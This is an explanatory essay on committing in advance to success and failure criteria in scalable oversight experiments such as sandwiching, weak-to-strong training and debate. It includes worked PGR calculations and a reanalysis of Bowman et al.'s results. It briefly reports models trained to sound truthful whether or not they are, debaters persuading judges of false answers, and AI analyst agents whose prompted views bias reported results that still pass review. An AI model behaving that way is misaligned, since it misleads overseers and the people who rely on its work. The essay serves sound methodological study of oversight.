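# Committing in advance to success thresholds and failure criteria for oversight experiments

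## What do oversight experiments measure, and what does it mean to commit to a result in advance?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. Developers train current models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they score highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where a human rater could not reliably say whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot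 separate true answers from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

In an oversight experiment, researchers measure how well a weaker supervisor, who may be a person or a smaller model, judges or trains a stronger system using a particular procedure, called the protocol. Such protocols are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production.

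### Testing by analogy

Researchers worry about situations in which nobody can check the system's answer. They cannot run an experiment in such a situation, because without the right answer they cannot tell whether the supervisor judged well. So they build a smaller version of the problem, using tasks whose answers they know and the supervisors do not, and grade the supervisors afterwards.

The supervisor's ignorance can have several sources. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people either specialised exam questions or five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments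 that most of the public knows little about. Burns and colleagues used a much smaller model as the supervisor.

These experiments all directly measure accuracy, meaning how often the supervisor, or the model the supervisor trained, ends up with the right answer. People care about a larger claim, that the same protocol would help with systems stronger than any expert. Inferring this from the accuracy results requires an argument by analogy, and Bowman and colleagues concede that current systems differ in many important ways from the future ones they have in mind. Even a careful experiment can't settle that argument, but the argument has no basis if the measured improvement isn't real.

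### Sandwiching, weak-to-strong training and debate

Sandwiching is named for the model's position between non-experts, who cannot do the task or check the model's work without help, and experts, who can. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. Their version has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and only then do the experts check the outcome. In the outer loop, researchers revise the protocol and run the inner loop again. The outer loop ends when the researchers judge whether any protocol of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. In their simplified first trial, participants could chat with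 a fixed model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys stood in for the experts.

Weak-to-strong training replaces the human supervisor with a small model. Burns and colleagues first train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then train a large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see what it can do under ideal supervision. They hope that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so that the weak labels can draw it out without the model also copying the supervisor's errors.

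Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In this zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one of their mathematical examples, Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, which the judge could never count. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice has to split it again, and so on, until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Real disputes seldom divide this neatly. Irving and colleagues treat their mathematical examples as analogies and leave it to experiment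 whether debate works with human judges.

A judge who does well after a debate may have been helped by the opponent's arguments, or simply by hearing someone knowledgeable talk. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy as a comparison. A single consultant argues for one answer, picked at random from a right and a wrong one, with no opponent. The judge can ask questions, and the consultant gets twice a debater's length limit so that the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge has a single source and cannot trust it. Every debater is an adversarial arguer, meaning a person or model whose job is to persuade the judge of an answer whether or not it is true. So is a consultant assigned the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that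 ordinary chatbot use is partly similar, since the user usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Researchers have also begun to ask judges for more than a correct verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy as a source of the reward labels used to train a stronger model.

### Floor, ceiling and the gap between them

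An accuracy of 70% could be a triumph or an embarrassment, depending on what the judges would have managed anyway and what was possible at best. Researchers therefore place the score between two others. The floor is the lower reference score, usually what the supervisor achieves without the protocol. The ceiling is the upper one, usually what full expert supervision or correct labels would achieve. Burns and colleagues combine the three numbers into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

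PGR = (score achieved − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose judges answer 60% of the questions correctly when working alone, 70% after following a debate, and 80% when they can read the full source text. The debate has recovered 10 of the 20 points available, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 would mean that the protocol added nothing, 1 that it closed the gap, and a negative value that judges would have done better without it. Sandwiching experiments can use the same measure. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the result of such experiments as the gap between the alignment achieved by non-experts and that achieved by experts.

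Researchers have to choose both reference scores, though. "Judges working alone" might mean judges who see only the question, or judges who get five minutes with the text. A different choice changes the PGR even when every judgment stays the same.

### What an advance commitment contains

An advance commitment is a dated record, made before anyone sees the results, of what researchers will measure and how they will interpret it. In preregistration, the public form of this commitment, researchers post the plan to an independent registry, which keeps a time-stamped copy. Medicine adopted the practice early. According to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister behavioural experiments on language models too.

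One reason to keep such records is that people who know how something turned out tend to believe they would have predicted it. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, looks at five health outcomes, finds a benefit on one of them, and concludes, perhaps honestly, that this was the relevant one.

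Oversight experiments also leave room to choose which results to report after seeing them. Carro and colleagues tested debate with a range of model judges, and in one setting they report that accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was (the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level). A team that chose a single judge to report after seeing these numbers could have claimed either that debate raised accuracy or that it lowered it.

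A usable commitment for an oversight experiment has seven parts. The examples below continue the invented debate about a text that the judges cannot read.

| Part | What it fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The one quantity that decides the verdict | PGR, computed from the share of questions that judges answer correctly after the debate |
| Reference points | What counts as floor and as ceiling | Floor: judges who see only the question. Ceiling: judges who read the whole text |
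| Success threshold | The value the primary outcome must reach for the protocol to count as having worked | A PGR of at least 0.5 |
| Failure criterion | A result that counts against the protocol | A PGR of 0.2 or lower |
| Validity conditions | What must hold for the test to be informative | The ceiling lies at least 10 points above the floor |
| Exclusions | Which data the researchers will leave out, and why | Debates in which a debater refuses to defend its assigned answer |
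| Stopping rule | When data collection, training or method development ends | After 400 judgments, with no change to the debaters' instructions once judging begins |

The failure criterion is the easiest part to leave out. If researchers record only a success threshold, they can still present a PGR of 0.15 as an encouraging first step. Under the example's failure criterion, they would have to report that the protocol failed. A PGR between 0.2 and 0.5 would be inconclusive, and it is better to say so before running the experiment.

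Validity conditions specify when a result is void, rather than a success or a failure. For example, if the judges already know most of the answers, the debate has no gap to close, and a poor PGR is not evidence about debate. That is a good reason to discard a trial, but it is also a convenient one after the trial has gone badly, so the condition should be written down first. Excluding participants raises the same worry. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of their two tasks and left one out of each group, because that person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and also beat the model. The decision makes sense, since someone who needs no help cannot stand in for a non-expert, but they acknowledge that it also makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. A one-sentence rule, written before the first participant starts,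 could exclude anyone who outscores the model unaided.

Researchers can still change the plan after committing to it. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 and disclose that they developed the consultancy comparison only in June. Nosek and colleagues discuss a psychologist who plans to observe 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep, which the psychologist had not planned for. They advise reporting what changed and why, so that readers can judge how much the changes matter. Researchers can also decide on some changes in advance. Vaccaro suggests rules such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

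### Exploring, confirming and getting it right the first time

These rules rest on a distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. Exploratory work looks for patterns and ideas, so researchers need freedom to follow the data. Confirmatory work tests a claim that the researchers stated beforehand, preferably on data that played no part in suggesting it. A single study can contain both, but readers can be misled if they mistake one for the other. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) endorses the view that preregistration helps people evaluate how severe a test was, meaning how likely a false claim would have been to fail it. If researchers fit a claim to the data afterwards, it is unlikely to fail on those data even if it is false.

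By this standard, the first published test of a new method is nearly always exploratory. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*. Nobody yet knows enough about the method to plan a proper test. Its inventors want it to do well and know how to get the best results from it. They have often tuned it on the same data they use to evaluate it. In the paper's survey of 115 biostatistics articles, 92% evaluated a method that the same article proposed, and none described its research as exploratory or confirmatory. The survey does not cover AI safety, but the same reasons apply to a paper that introduces an oversight protocol and reports its first trial.

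The purpose of oversight research gives a further reason to care. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that let people carry out the inner loop correctly "on the first attempt", without feedback from the outer loop. Once a system outperforms every expert, no expert can check the outcome and send the supervisors back to try again.

Suppose a team runs a debate protocol and its judges reach 62%. The team rewrites the judges' instructions, adds a round, tries a different prompt for the debaters, and on the twelfth version gets 70%. Some of that rise may be luck with these particular questions. Even if all of it is real, the team picked version twelve by comparing twelve scores against the known answers. People supervising a system that no expert can check would have no such scores to guide their choice. The experiment has shown that a good version exists, but it did not test whether anyone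 could have found it without the answers, which is the question Bowman and colleagues want settled.

Researchers in published experiments do consult the correct answers along the way, and they report doing so. Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each question, and they note that this removes a major difficulty of the real problem, which is recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use. Michael and colleagues also showed their judges the answer after every debate. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks. This is legitimate, since researchers run the outer loop to learn from it. But a claim about first attempts needs another trial after the learning stops. The team has to freeze the protocol, record what would count as success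 and as failure, and run it once on tasks that nobody used while developing the method.

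## How does choosing the measure afterwards turn a weak result into a success?

A team that has frozen its protocol and run it once on fresh tasks can still choose how to score the results after seeing them. Suppose that in a debate trial like the invented one above, judges who see only the question get 60% right, judges who follow the debate get 62%, and judges who read the whole text get 80%. The PGR is 0.1, below the example's failure criterion of 0.2.

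The same trial contains better-looking numbers. The judges also stated how confident they were, and the share of their mistakes made with high confidence fell from 30% to 22%. If the team writes a paper about overconfidence instead, it has changed its outcome measure. The team also ran consultancy, where judges reached only 54% accuracy. If it uses consultancy as the comparison, it can report a gain of eight points instead of two. Accuracy rose from 50% to 58% on the harder half of the questions, where the ceiling was 70% (a PGR of 0.4), but fell from 70% to 66% on the easier half. If the team reports only the harder half, it has changed which questions it counts.

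All of these numbers are accurate, and any of them might reflect a real effect. But a trial with this many measures will often produce a good result on at least one by luck.

### The arithmetic of extra chances

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up in no more than 5% of experiments when the protocol does nothing. A single test of a useless protocol therefore has a 95% chance of finding nothing. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and k independent tests with probability 0.95^k. The chance that at least one of them comes out significant is

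1 − 0.95^k

If an oversight protocol has no real effect and a team tests it on k independent measures at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. This is about 23% for 5 measures, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Some of these false positives would make the protocol look harmful. If the team counts only improvements, the chance is 1 − 0.975^k, or about 12% for 5 measures and 22% for 10, compared with 2.5% for a single measure.

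Measures from one trial are seldom independent, because they come from the same verdicts. If two measures always move together, the second adds no extra chance of a false positive. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated experiments with no real effect and got a false positive roughly 40% of the time when they could pick from ten uncorrelated outcomes. The rate fell as the correlation rose. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, give a rate of 34% for ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.2, using tests for a difference in one direction only.

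Researchers can also take several liberties at once. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments per scenario. Each experiment started with groups of 20 that had no true difference between them, and they counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| What the simulated researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
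| Choose between two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, reproduced the last figure and counted up to 96 tests behind it. If those tests were independent, the chance of a false positive would be 99%. Because they overlap heavily, the chance is about the same as for 18 independent tests.

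Wegener and colleagues also made the groups ten times larger, and the rate barely changed (60.1%). With more data, chance differences shrink, but so does the difference needed for significance. This is one reason to state a success threshold as an effect size. In a large trial with a wide gap between floor and ceiling, chance will seldom produce a PGR of 0.5.

Simmons and colleagues then got an impossible result from real participants. They reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger afterwards than those who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). In their fuller account, the same study had 34 students, a third song, about a dozen measures and no planned end to data collection. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the difference was not significant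 (p = 0.33).

How much harm such flexibility does to a field depends on the share of tested ideas that are right, and nobody knows this base rate for oversight protocols. Ulrich and Miller argue that the base rate affects replication more than questionable practices do, partly because flexible researchers also detect more real effects. Suppose half of all oversight protocols work, and an honest test detects a working one half of the time and has a 5% false-positive rate. About 9% of the significant results are then false. If flexibility raises the false-positive rate to 30% and the detection rate to 80%, the false share rises to 27%. If only one protocol in ten works, the false share is 47% with honest tests and 77% with flexible ones.

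### Why nobody has to cheat

Simmons and colleagues attribute this behaviour to ambiguity about the right decision and the wish for a significant result. They looked at how researchers in roughly 30 psychology articles discarded reaction times that were "too fast". Some set the cutoff at 100 milliseconds, others at 150, 200 or 300, and others dropped the fastest 2.5%. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely prefer the one that happens to produce a significant result. A team running a debate experiment has the same problem when it decides how many seconds a judge must spend on a transcript before the verdict counts.

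A team can run only one test and still have a multiple-comparisons problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish a researcher who tries many tests and reports the best from one who runs a single sensible test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. They think the second case is more common. The 5% error rate describes what would happen over many repetitions of the experiment, so it depends on which tests the researcher would have run on other data.

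In the example of hard and easy questions, if debate helps overall, the team reports that. If it helps only on hard questions, the team explains that judges benefit where they most need help. If it helps only on easy ones, the team explains that judges must understand a subject a little before they can follow an argument about it. Even if the team runs only one test, it chooses that test after seeing which explanation fits the data, and the choice between the two halves alone gives a useless protocol nearly a 10% chance of a significant result.

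Gelman and Loken give a real example from two studies that the same psychology journal published in 2013. Both examined whether women's behaviour changes with fertility over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an effect on the colour of clothing. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. The clothing researchers objected that they had tested one specific hypothesis and had not searched the data for a result. Gelman and Loken accept this, but reply that the hypothesis was loose enough to fit many patterns in the data.

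Researchers who think a paper should report what the data showed, whatever the plan was, have to give up the p-value as evidence, because it no longer measures how surprising the result would be if there were no real effect. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this view, since most of their own research also develops in response to the data.

Sometimes researchers change the hypothesis itself. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting an idea that came from the data as if it had come first. Stefan and Schönbrodt contrast it with p-hacking, in which the researcher keeps the hypothesis and adjusts the analysis until the data support it. The overconfidence paper in the opening example would be a case of HARKing if the team claimed in the introduction that they had set out to study overconfidence. The finding might still be true, but this trial could not have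 refuted it, because the team would not have written that introduction if confidence had not improved.

### Counting the choices in a debate experiment

Researchers have many such decisions to make when they run debate experiments with a language model as the judge. The options below are invented, but none is unusual.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Any of four current models | 4 |
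| Judge's prompt | Plain; with a warning that debaters may lie; with a request to reason first | 3 |
| Baseline | Question only; consultancy; one debater's opening statement | 3 |
| Metric | Share correct; average probability given to the right answer; share of confident mistakes | 3 |
| Questions | All; the harder half; those on which the judge alone was unsure | 3 |
| Verdicts the scoring program cannot read | Drop them; count them as wrong; ask again | 3 |

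Together, these options make 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 972 versions of one experiment. The team would have to run the 36 set-ups from the first three rows, but could then score each one in the 27 ways given by the other rows with almost no extra work.

If debate made no difference in any of the 972 versions, about 49 would still pass a 5% test on average, and around half of those would favour debate. Correlation between the versions doesn't change this average, but it makes false positives occur together, so some repetitions of the whole exercise would contain very few and others hundreds. A team that got hundreds could run a dozen "robustness checks" and pass them all, even though debate had no effect.

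### Cheap runs and many defensible choices

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually prone to this problem. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many a team can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. An experiment on AI agents allows as many choices as a study of people, and running another version takes seconds and costs pennies.

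Her catalogue contains 31 choices in seven groups: selecting the model, setting up its environment, writing the prompt, designing the tasks, processing the responses, analysing them and reporting the results. Several are easy to overlook in a debate trial. Researchers can allow more reasoning in one condition than another, change the number of agents or their roles, reorder the parts of a prompt, or retry failed responses selectively. They can also run pilots without reporting them, which readers of the paper usually can't detect.

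To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 specifications. For each she computed an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if estimates move towards it and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could choose three models from different families, report consistent human-like anchoring in all of them, and leave out the specifications that gave contrary results.

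Vaccaro offers this as an illustration, so it should not be read as an error rate. Much of the spread may be real, since models and questions differ, and only the outlier rule is purely an analysis choice. But selective reporting would mislead readers just as badly if the differences were real. Debate experiments have the same problem. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' accuracy rose with one model and fell with another.

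Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, provide more direct evidence about using models as judges. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and compared the conclusions with those from the original human labels. Even with the best models they tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, more often because the labels hid a true effect than because they created a false one. By choosing among the models and a few reworded prompts, they could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. The error rate was highest near the significance threshold, where it approached 70%. A judge's verdict on a debate is also a label, so a narrow win for debate measured with one judge model and one prompt deserves suspicion.

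AI agents also make it quick and cheap to try many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Half of the agents had a short prompt stating a pro-immigration view and half an anti-immigration one, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report, which took 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The two groups reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with those views. It shrank but did not disappear when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes. Across four such questions, 86% of the reported analyses passed another AI system's review for major errors. That reviewer saw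 about as much detail as a published paper gives, so a careful referee could easily miss this kind of selection.

It is less clear how much belief alone matters. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. The rate at which agents declared a hypothesis supported differed only modestly between those told it was plausible and those told it was implausible. The gap was much larger, at 34 to 66 percentage points, between those told it was implausible and those openly encouraged to search for support. Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 models before choosing, which may have given their beliefs more opportunity to affect the result. Bertran and colleagues had also told every agent in advance which quantity to estimate, and the agents still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect. An oversight team that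 names accuracy as its primary outcome therefore still has to write down how it will calculate accuracy.

### Why a held-out test set does not solve the problem

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against fooling themselves by scoring a system on examples they held out during development. This catches a system that has merely fit the quirks of the development examples, provided the researchers chose the scoring rule beforehand. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments have no test set to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation.

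Suppose the debate team saves 200 questions until its protocol is final. This protects against instructions that suit only the development questions. But once the judges have answered the saved questions, the team has new accuracies, confidence ratings and consultancy scores, and a harder and an easier half of the questions. It can change the outcome, the comparison or the questions it counts, as before. Publishing the code does not prevent this either, because other researchers can reproduce the analysis the team chose but cannot see the ones it abandoned.

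New data help if the team keeps its analysis unchanged. In Wegener and colleagues' simulations, a researcher who took all four liberties got a false positive in 61% of single studies. When the same analysis had to succeed in two studies, with the effect in the same direction, the rate fell to 5.7%. That protection depends on reporting both studies. If the researcher could run two and publish whichever worked, the rate rose to 79%.

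Gelman and Loken recommend following an exploratory experiment with a replication whose analysis the researchers fix in advance. They cite a team that found a large effect linking political attitudes to perceptual judgment and, before publishing, repeated the study on a large new sample. The team estimated that the second study had a more than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

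Vaccaro's preregistration template is meant to close off the choices in her catalogue. Researchers name the exact version of every model, its settings and its budget, and copy the prompts word for word. They state the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and say how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. If a model scores the responses, they specify its version and prompt too. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, since someone who registers the fifteenth prompt they tried may have picked it because it gave the expected result. They also confirm that data collection has not started.

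Vaccaro takes up an objection from Horton and colleagues that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low price makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a version that works. A harder objection to answer is that any single version is arbitrary, and a result from one judge model and one prompt may not hold for others. Vaccaro suggests registering a range of versions together with a rule for combining them. The debate team could commit to running all four judge models with all three prompts, and to calling debate a success only if the median PGR of the twelve combinations reaches 0.5. It would then have to publish all twelve results, including any in which debate made the judge worse.

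## How much of the gap between non-experts and experts was closed?

The first sandwiching experiment (Bowman et al., 2022) closed either 37% or 83% of the gap between non-experts and experts, depending on which rows of its results table go into the PGR formula. The paper reported accuracies rather than PGRs, so the shares of the gap in this section are calculated from its figures.

The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each of two tasks. Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, and then 100 different questions alone. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which draws largely on practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. The other used questions about long texts from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit. The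 results exclude the person in each task who did best unaided, leaving four per task.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Vote of four people, unaided | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, shown five solved examples | 61.9 | – |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
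| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The votes give more weight to confident answers. For one person on QuALITY, the formula gives

(76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9 = 63%

Other rows give other results:

| Floor, then score achieved | QuALITY | MMLU | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person unaided, then one person with the model | 63% | 55% | How far does the assistant bring a non-expert towards expert accuracy? |
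| Best model-only score, then one person with the model | 37% | 40% | How much does a non-expert add to what the model can do by itself? |
| Vote of four unaided, then vote of four with the model | 83% | 50% | How far does the assistant bring a small team? |

These questions are all sensible, but they can lead to different verdicts. With the thresholds from the invented debate trial (success at a PGR of 0.5, failure at 0.2), the assistant succeeds on both tasks under the first version, but its results on both are inconclusive under the second. Voting raises the figure for QuALITY by 20 points but lowers the figure for MMLU by 5. People know different things on MMLU, so voting helps them a lot even without the model, while four people who haven't read the QuALITY text gain almost nothing by voting.

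The instructions for QuALITY came closest to setting a target. Participants read that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right, and that the researchers wanted to see whether people could get "80 or 90%". This was probably meant as encouragement. If it had been a success threshold, the individual average of 76.8% would have missed it and the 86.0% reached by voting would have met it.

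### Where the expert score comes from

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured its expert ceiling. Three people read each text without a time limit, and their majority answer was right on 93.5% of 367 questions. An "expert" here is someone who has read the text.

But this is a group score, and the 63% above compares it with individual scores. Single readers agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time, which would raise the share of the gap closed to 66%. Those readers' own answers helped to decide the official ones, so 91.2% is slightly inflated. The readers were also good at the task, since only 45 of the 148 people who took the qualifying test passed it, and Pang and colleagues later dropped 11 for low accuracy. The ceiling therefore excludes the weakest readers, while Bowman's floor was calculated without the strongest reader in its group.

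The MMLU ceiling is an estimate of how experts would score. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the test, used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they were available, such as about 87% for US medical licensing exams, and "an educated guess" for the other subjects. The resulting estimate was 89.8%, which Bowman and colleagues round to 90% and describe as hypothesised. Using 89.8% changes the first MMLU figure only from 55% to 56%. But if real experts would score 85%, the assistant closed 65% of the gap, and if they would score 95%, it closed 48%. With a success threshold of 50%, whether the experiment succeeded would therefore depend on the estimated expert score.

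*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong official answer or more than one right answer. An expert who answers such a question correctly may lose the point.

Real experts' scores can also fail to be a ceiling. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts with novices who used language models. On one benchmark, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%, which gives a PGR above 1 if the experts scored higher than unaided novices. On another, the experts scored 32.5% and a model working alone scored 49.2%, so the model's score wasn't between those of the novices and the experts. On MMLU, models now score above 90% (Phan, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*), which puts them at or above the estimated expert score. A team can guard against both cases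 by requiring, as a validity condition, that experts outscore the model by a stated margin on the same questions.

### What "unaided" allows

The floor is just as easy to move. The paper that introduced MMLU also reports that unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. Bowman and colleagues were right to measure their floor by testing their own participants. If they had taken it from the literature, as they did their ceiling, they could have used the 34.5% and reported closing 74% of the gap instead of 55%.

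Practice can also raise the floor. Pang and colleagues tested people who had only 45 seconds with each text. Their average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. Bowman's QuALITY participants closed 69% of the gap if the first score is the floor, and 52% if the last one is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise when people checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the study to 82.7% in a later one. By then, the form of AI help that had worked best no longer improved on unaided checking.

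The size of the gap also depends on which tools non-experts can use without the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 people 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of research suggestions from GPT-4. They scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Ten more people had only web search, and they averaged 73%. In another experiment by the same team, people without web search scored 55% on questions from similar subjects before they consulted a model. If "unaided" includes a search engine, people have almost nothing to gain from the model on such questions.

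A time limit can affect the floor, which is the score people get without assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants reviewed court cases with an AI assistant's recommendations and others without them. Everyone had ten minutes per case, and the website marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied. If people without the assistant run out of time more often, their score depends partly on how often "satisfied" is correct.

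Researchers should therefore specify in advance what unaided participants may use, how long they have, how much practice they get and how unfinished answers are treated. They should also measure the floor in the same period as the assisted score. Bowman and colleagues ran the unaided round second, so any benefit from practice would have raised the floor and made the assistant look less useful. This order was cautious, but it caused problems when some participants turned out to be too good at the task.

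### Participants who know too much

Bowman and colleagues left out one participant on each task. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, while the others averaged 57%. The gap was wider on QuALITY, where the person left out scored 89% and the other four averaged 49%. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They call the resulting selection effect "real but unavoidable".

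If the excluded participants are included, the unaided averages rise from 57.2% to about 63% on MMLU and from 48.6% to about 57% on QuALITY. The published results leave out their assisted answers, so we can't tell whether the model misled them, and the effect on the PGR depends on what we assume. If each had scored the same with the model as without it, the five participants would have closed 53% of the gap on MMLU and 61% on QuALITY, only slightly less than before. If the model had misled them and lowered their scores to the others' assisted average, the figures would be 47% and 55%.

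Excluding one participant matters more for whether MMLU was a valid sandwiching task, meaning one where the model outperforms non-experts but not experts. The four remaining participants scored the same as the model did when asked directly (57.2%), and all five together would have scored higher. Even the four narrowly beat the model's best score when they voted as a team. The model was clearly stronger only when its best score was compared with that of single participants.

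Was the selection effect unavoidable? Somebody had to exclude people who didn't need help. But because the unaided round came last, nobody could identify them from their scores until all the assisted answers were in. A rule that excludes anyone who outscores the model therefore needs a screening test before the trial:

Before the trial, and without help, each candidate answers 50 questions from the same source as the test questions. The trial does not reuse these questions. The researchers exclude and replace anyone who outscores the model's best result on them, and report how many people they excluded. Once the trial begins, they keep everyone, however well they do.

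Researchers use separate questions to decide whom to exclude because a high score is partly luck. If they excluded people for doing well on the same questions that set the floor, they would remove some lucky scores as well as skilled people, which would lower the floor. The rule uses the model's best result because a bar of 57.2% on MMLU would probably have excluded about half the group.

A few high scorers can substantially raise a small group's average. In Recchia and colleagues' study, two of the ten web-only participants scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Without those two, the web-only average falls from 73% to 69%.

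For the experiment in which people chatted with a model, Recchia and colleagues preregistered a different kind of exclusion. They replaced anyone who spent less than two minutes per question on average or failed more than three comprehension checks. These criteria remove careless people but not able ones. To keep out experts, they had planned to recruit people with no professional experience in medicine or law and no knowledge of Lojban, and to widen the pool if too few signed up. Too few signed up, so they dropped the restriction. Because they had written down this fallback in advance, readers can see that it wasn't a response to the results.

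### Beating the model as well as the unaided human

When the gap is measured from unaided human accuracy, an oversight protocol looks better as models improve, even if participants do no oversight. For example, a QuALITY participant who ignores the text and copies the model's answers raises accuracy from 48.6% to 59.2%, which closes 24% of the gap. Copying the best of the model's 20 attempts closes 41%, and copying a model that is right 85% of the time would close 81%.

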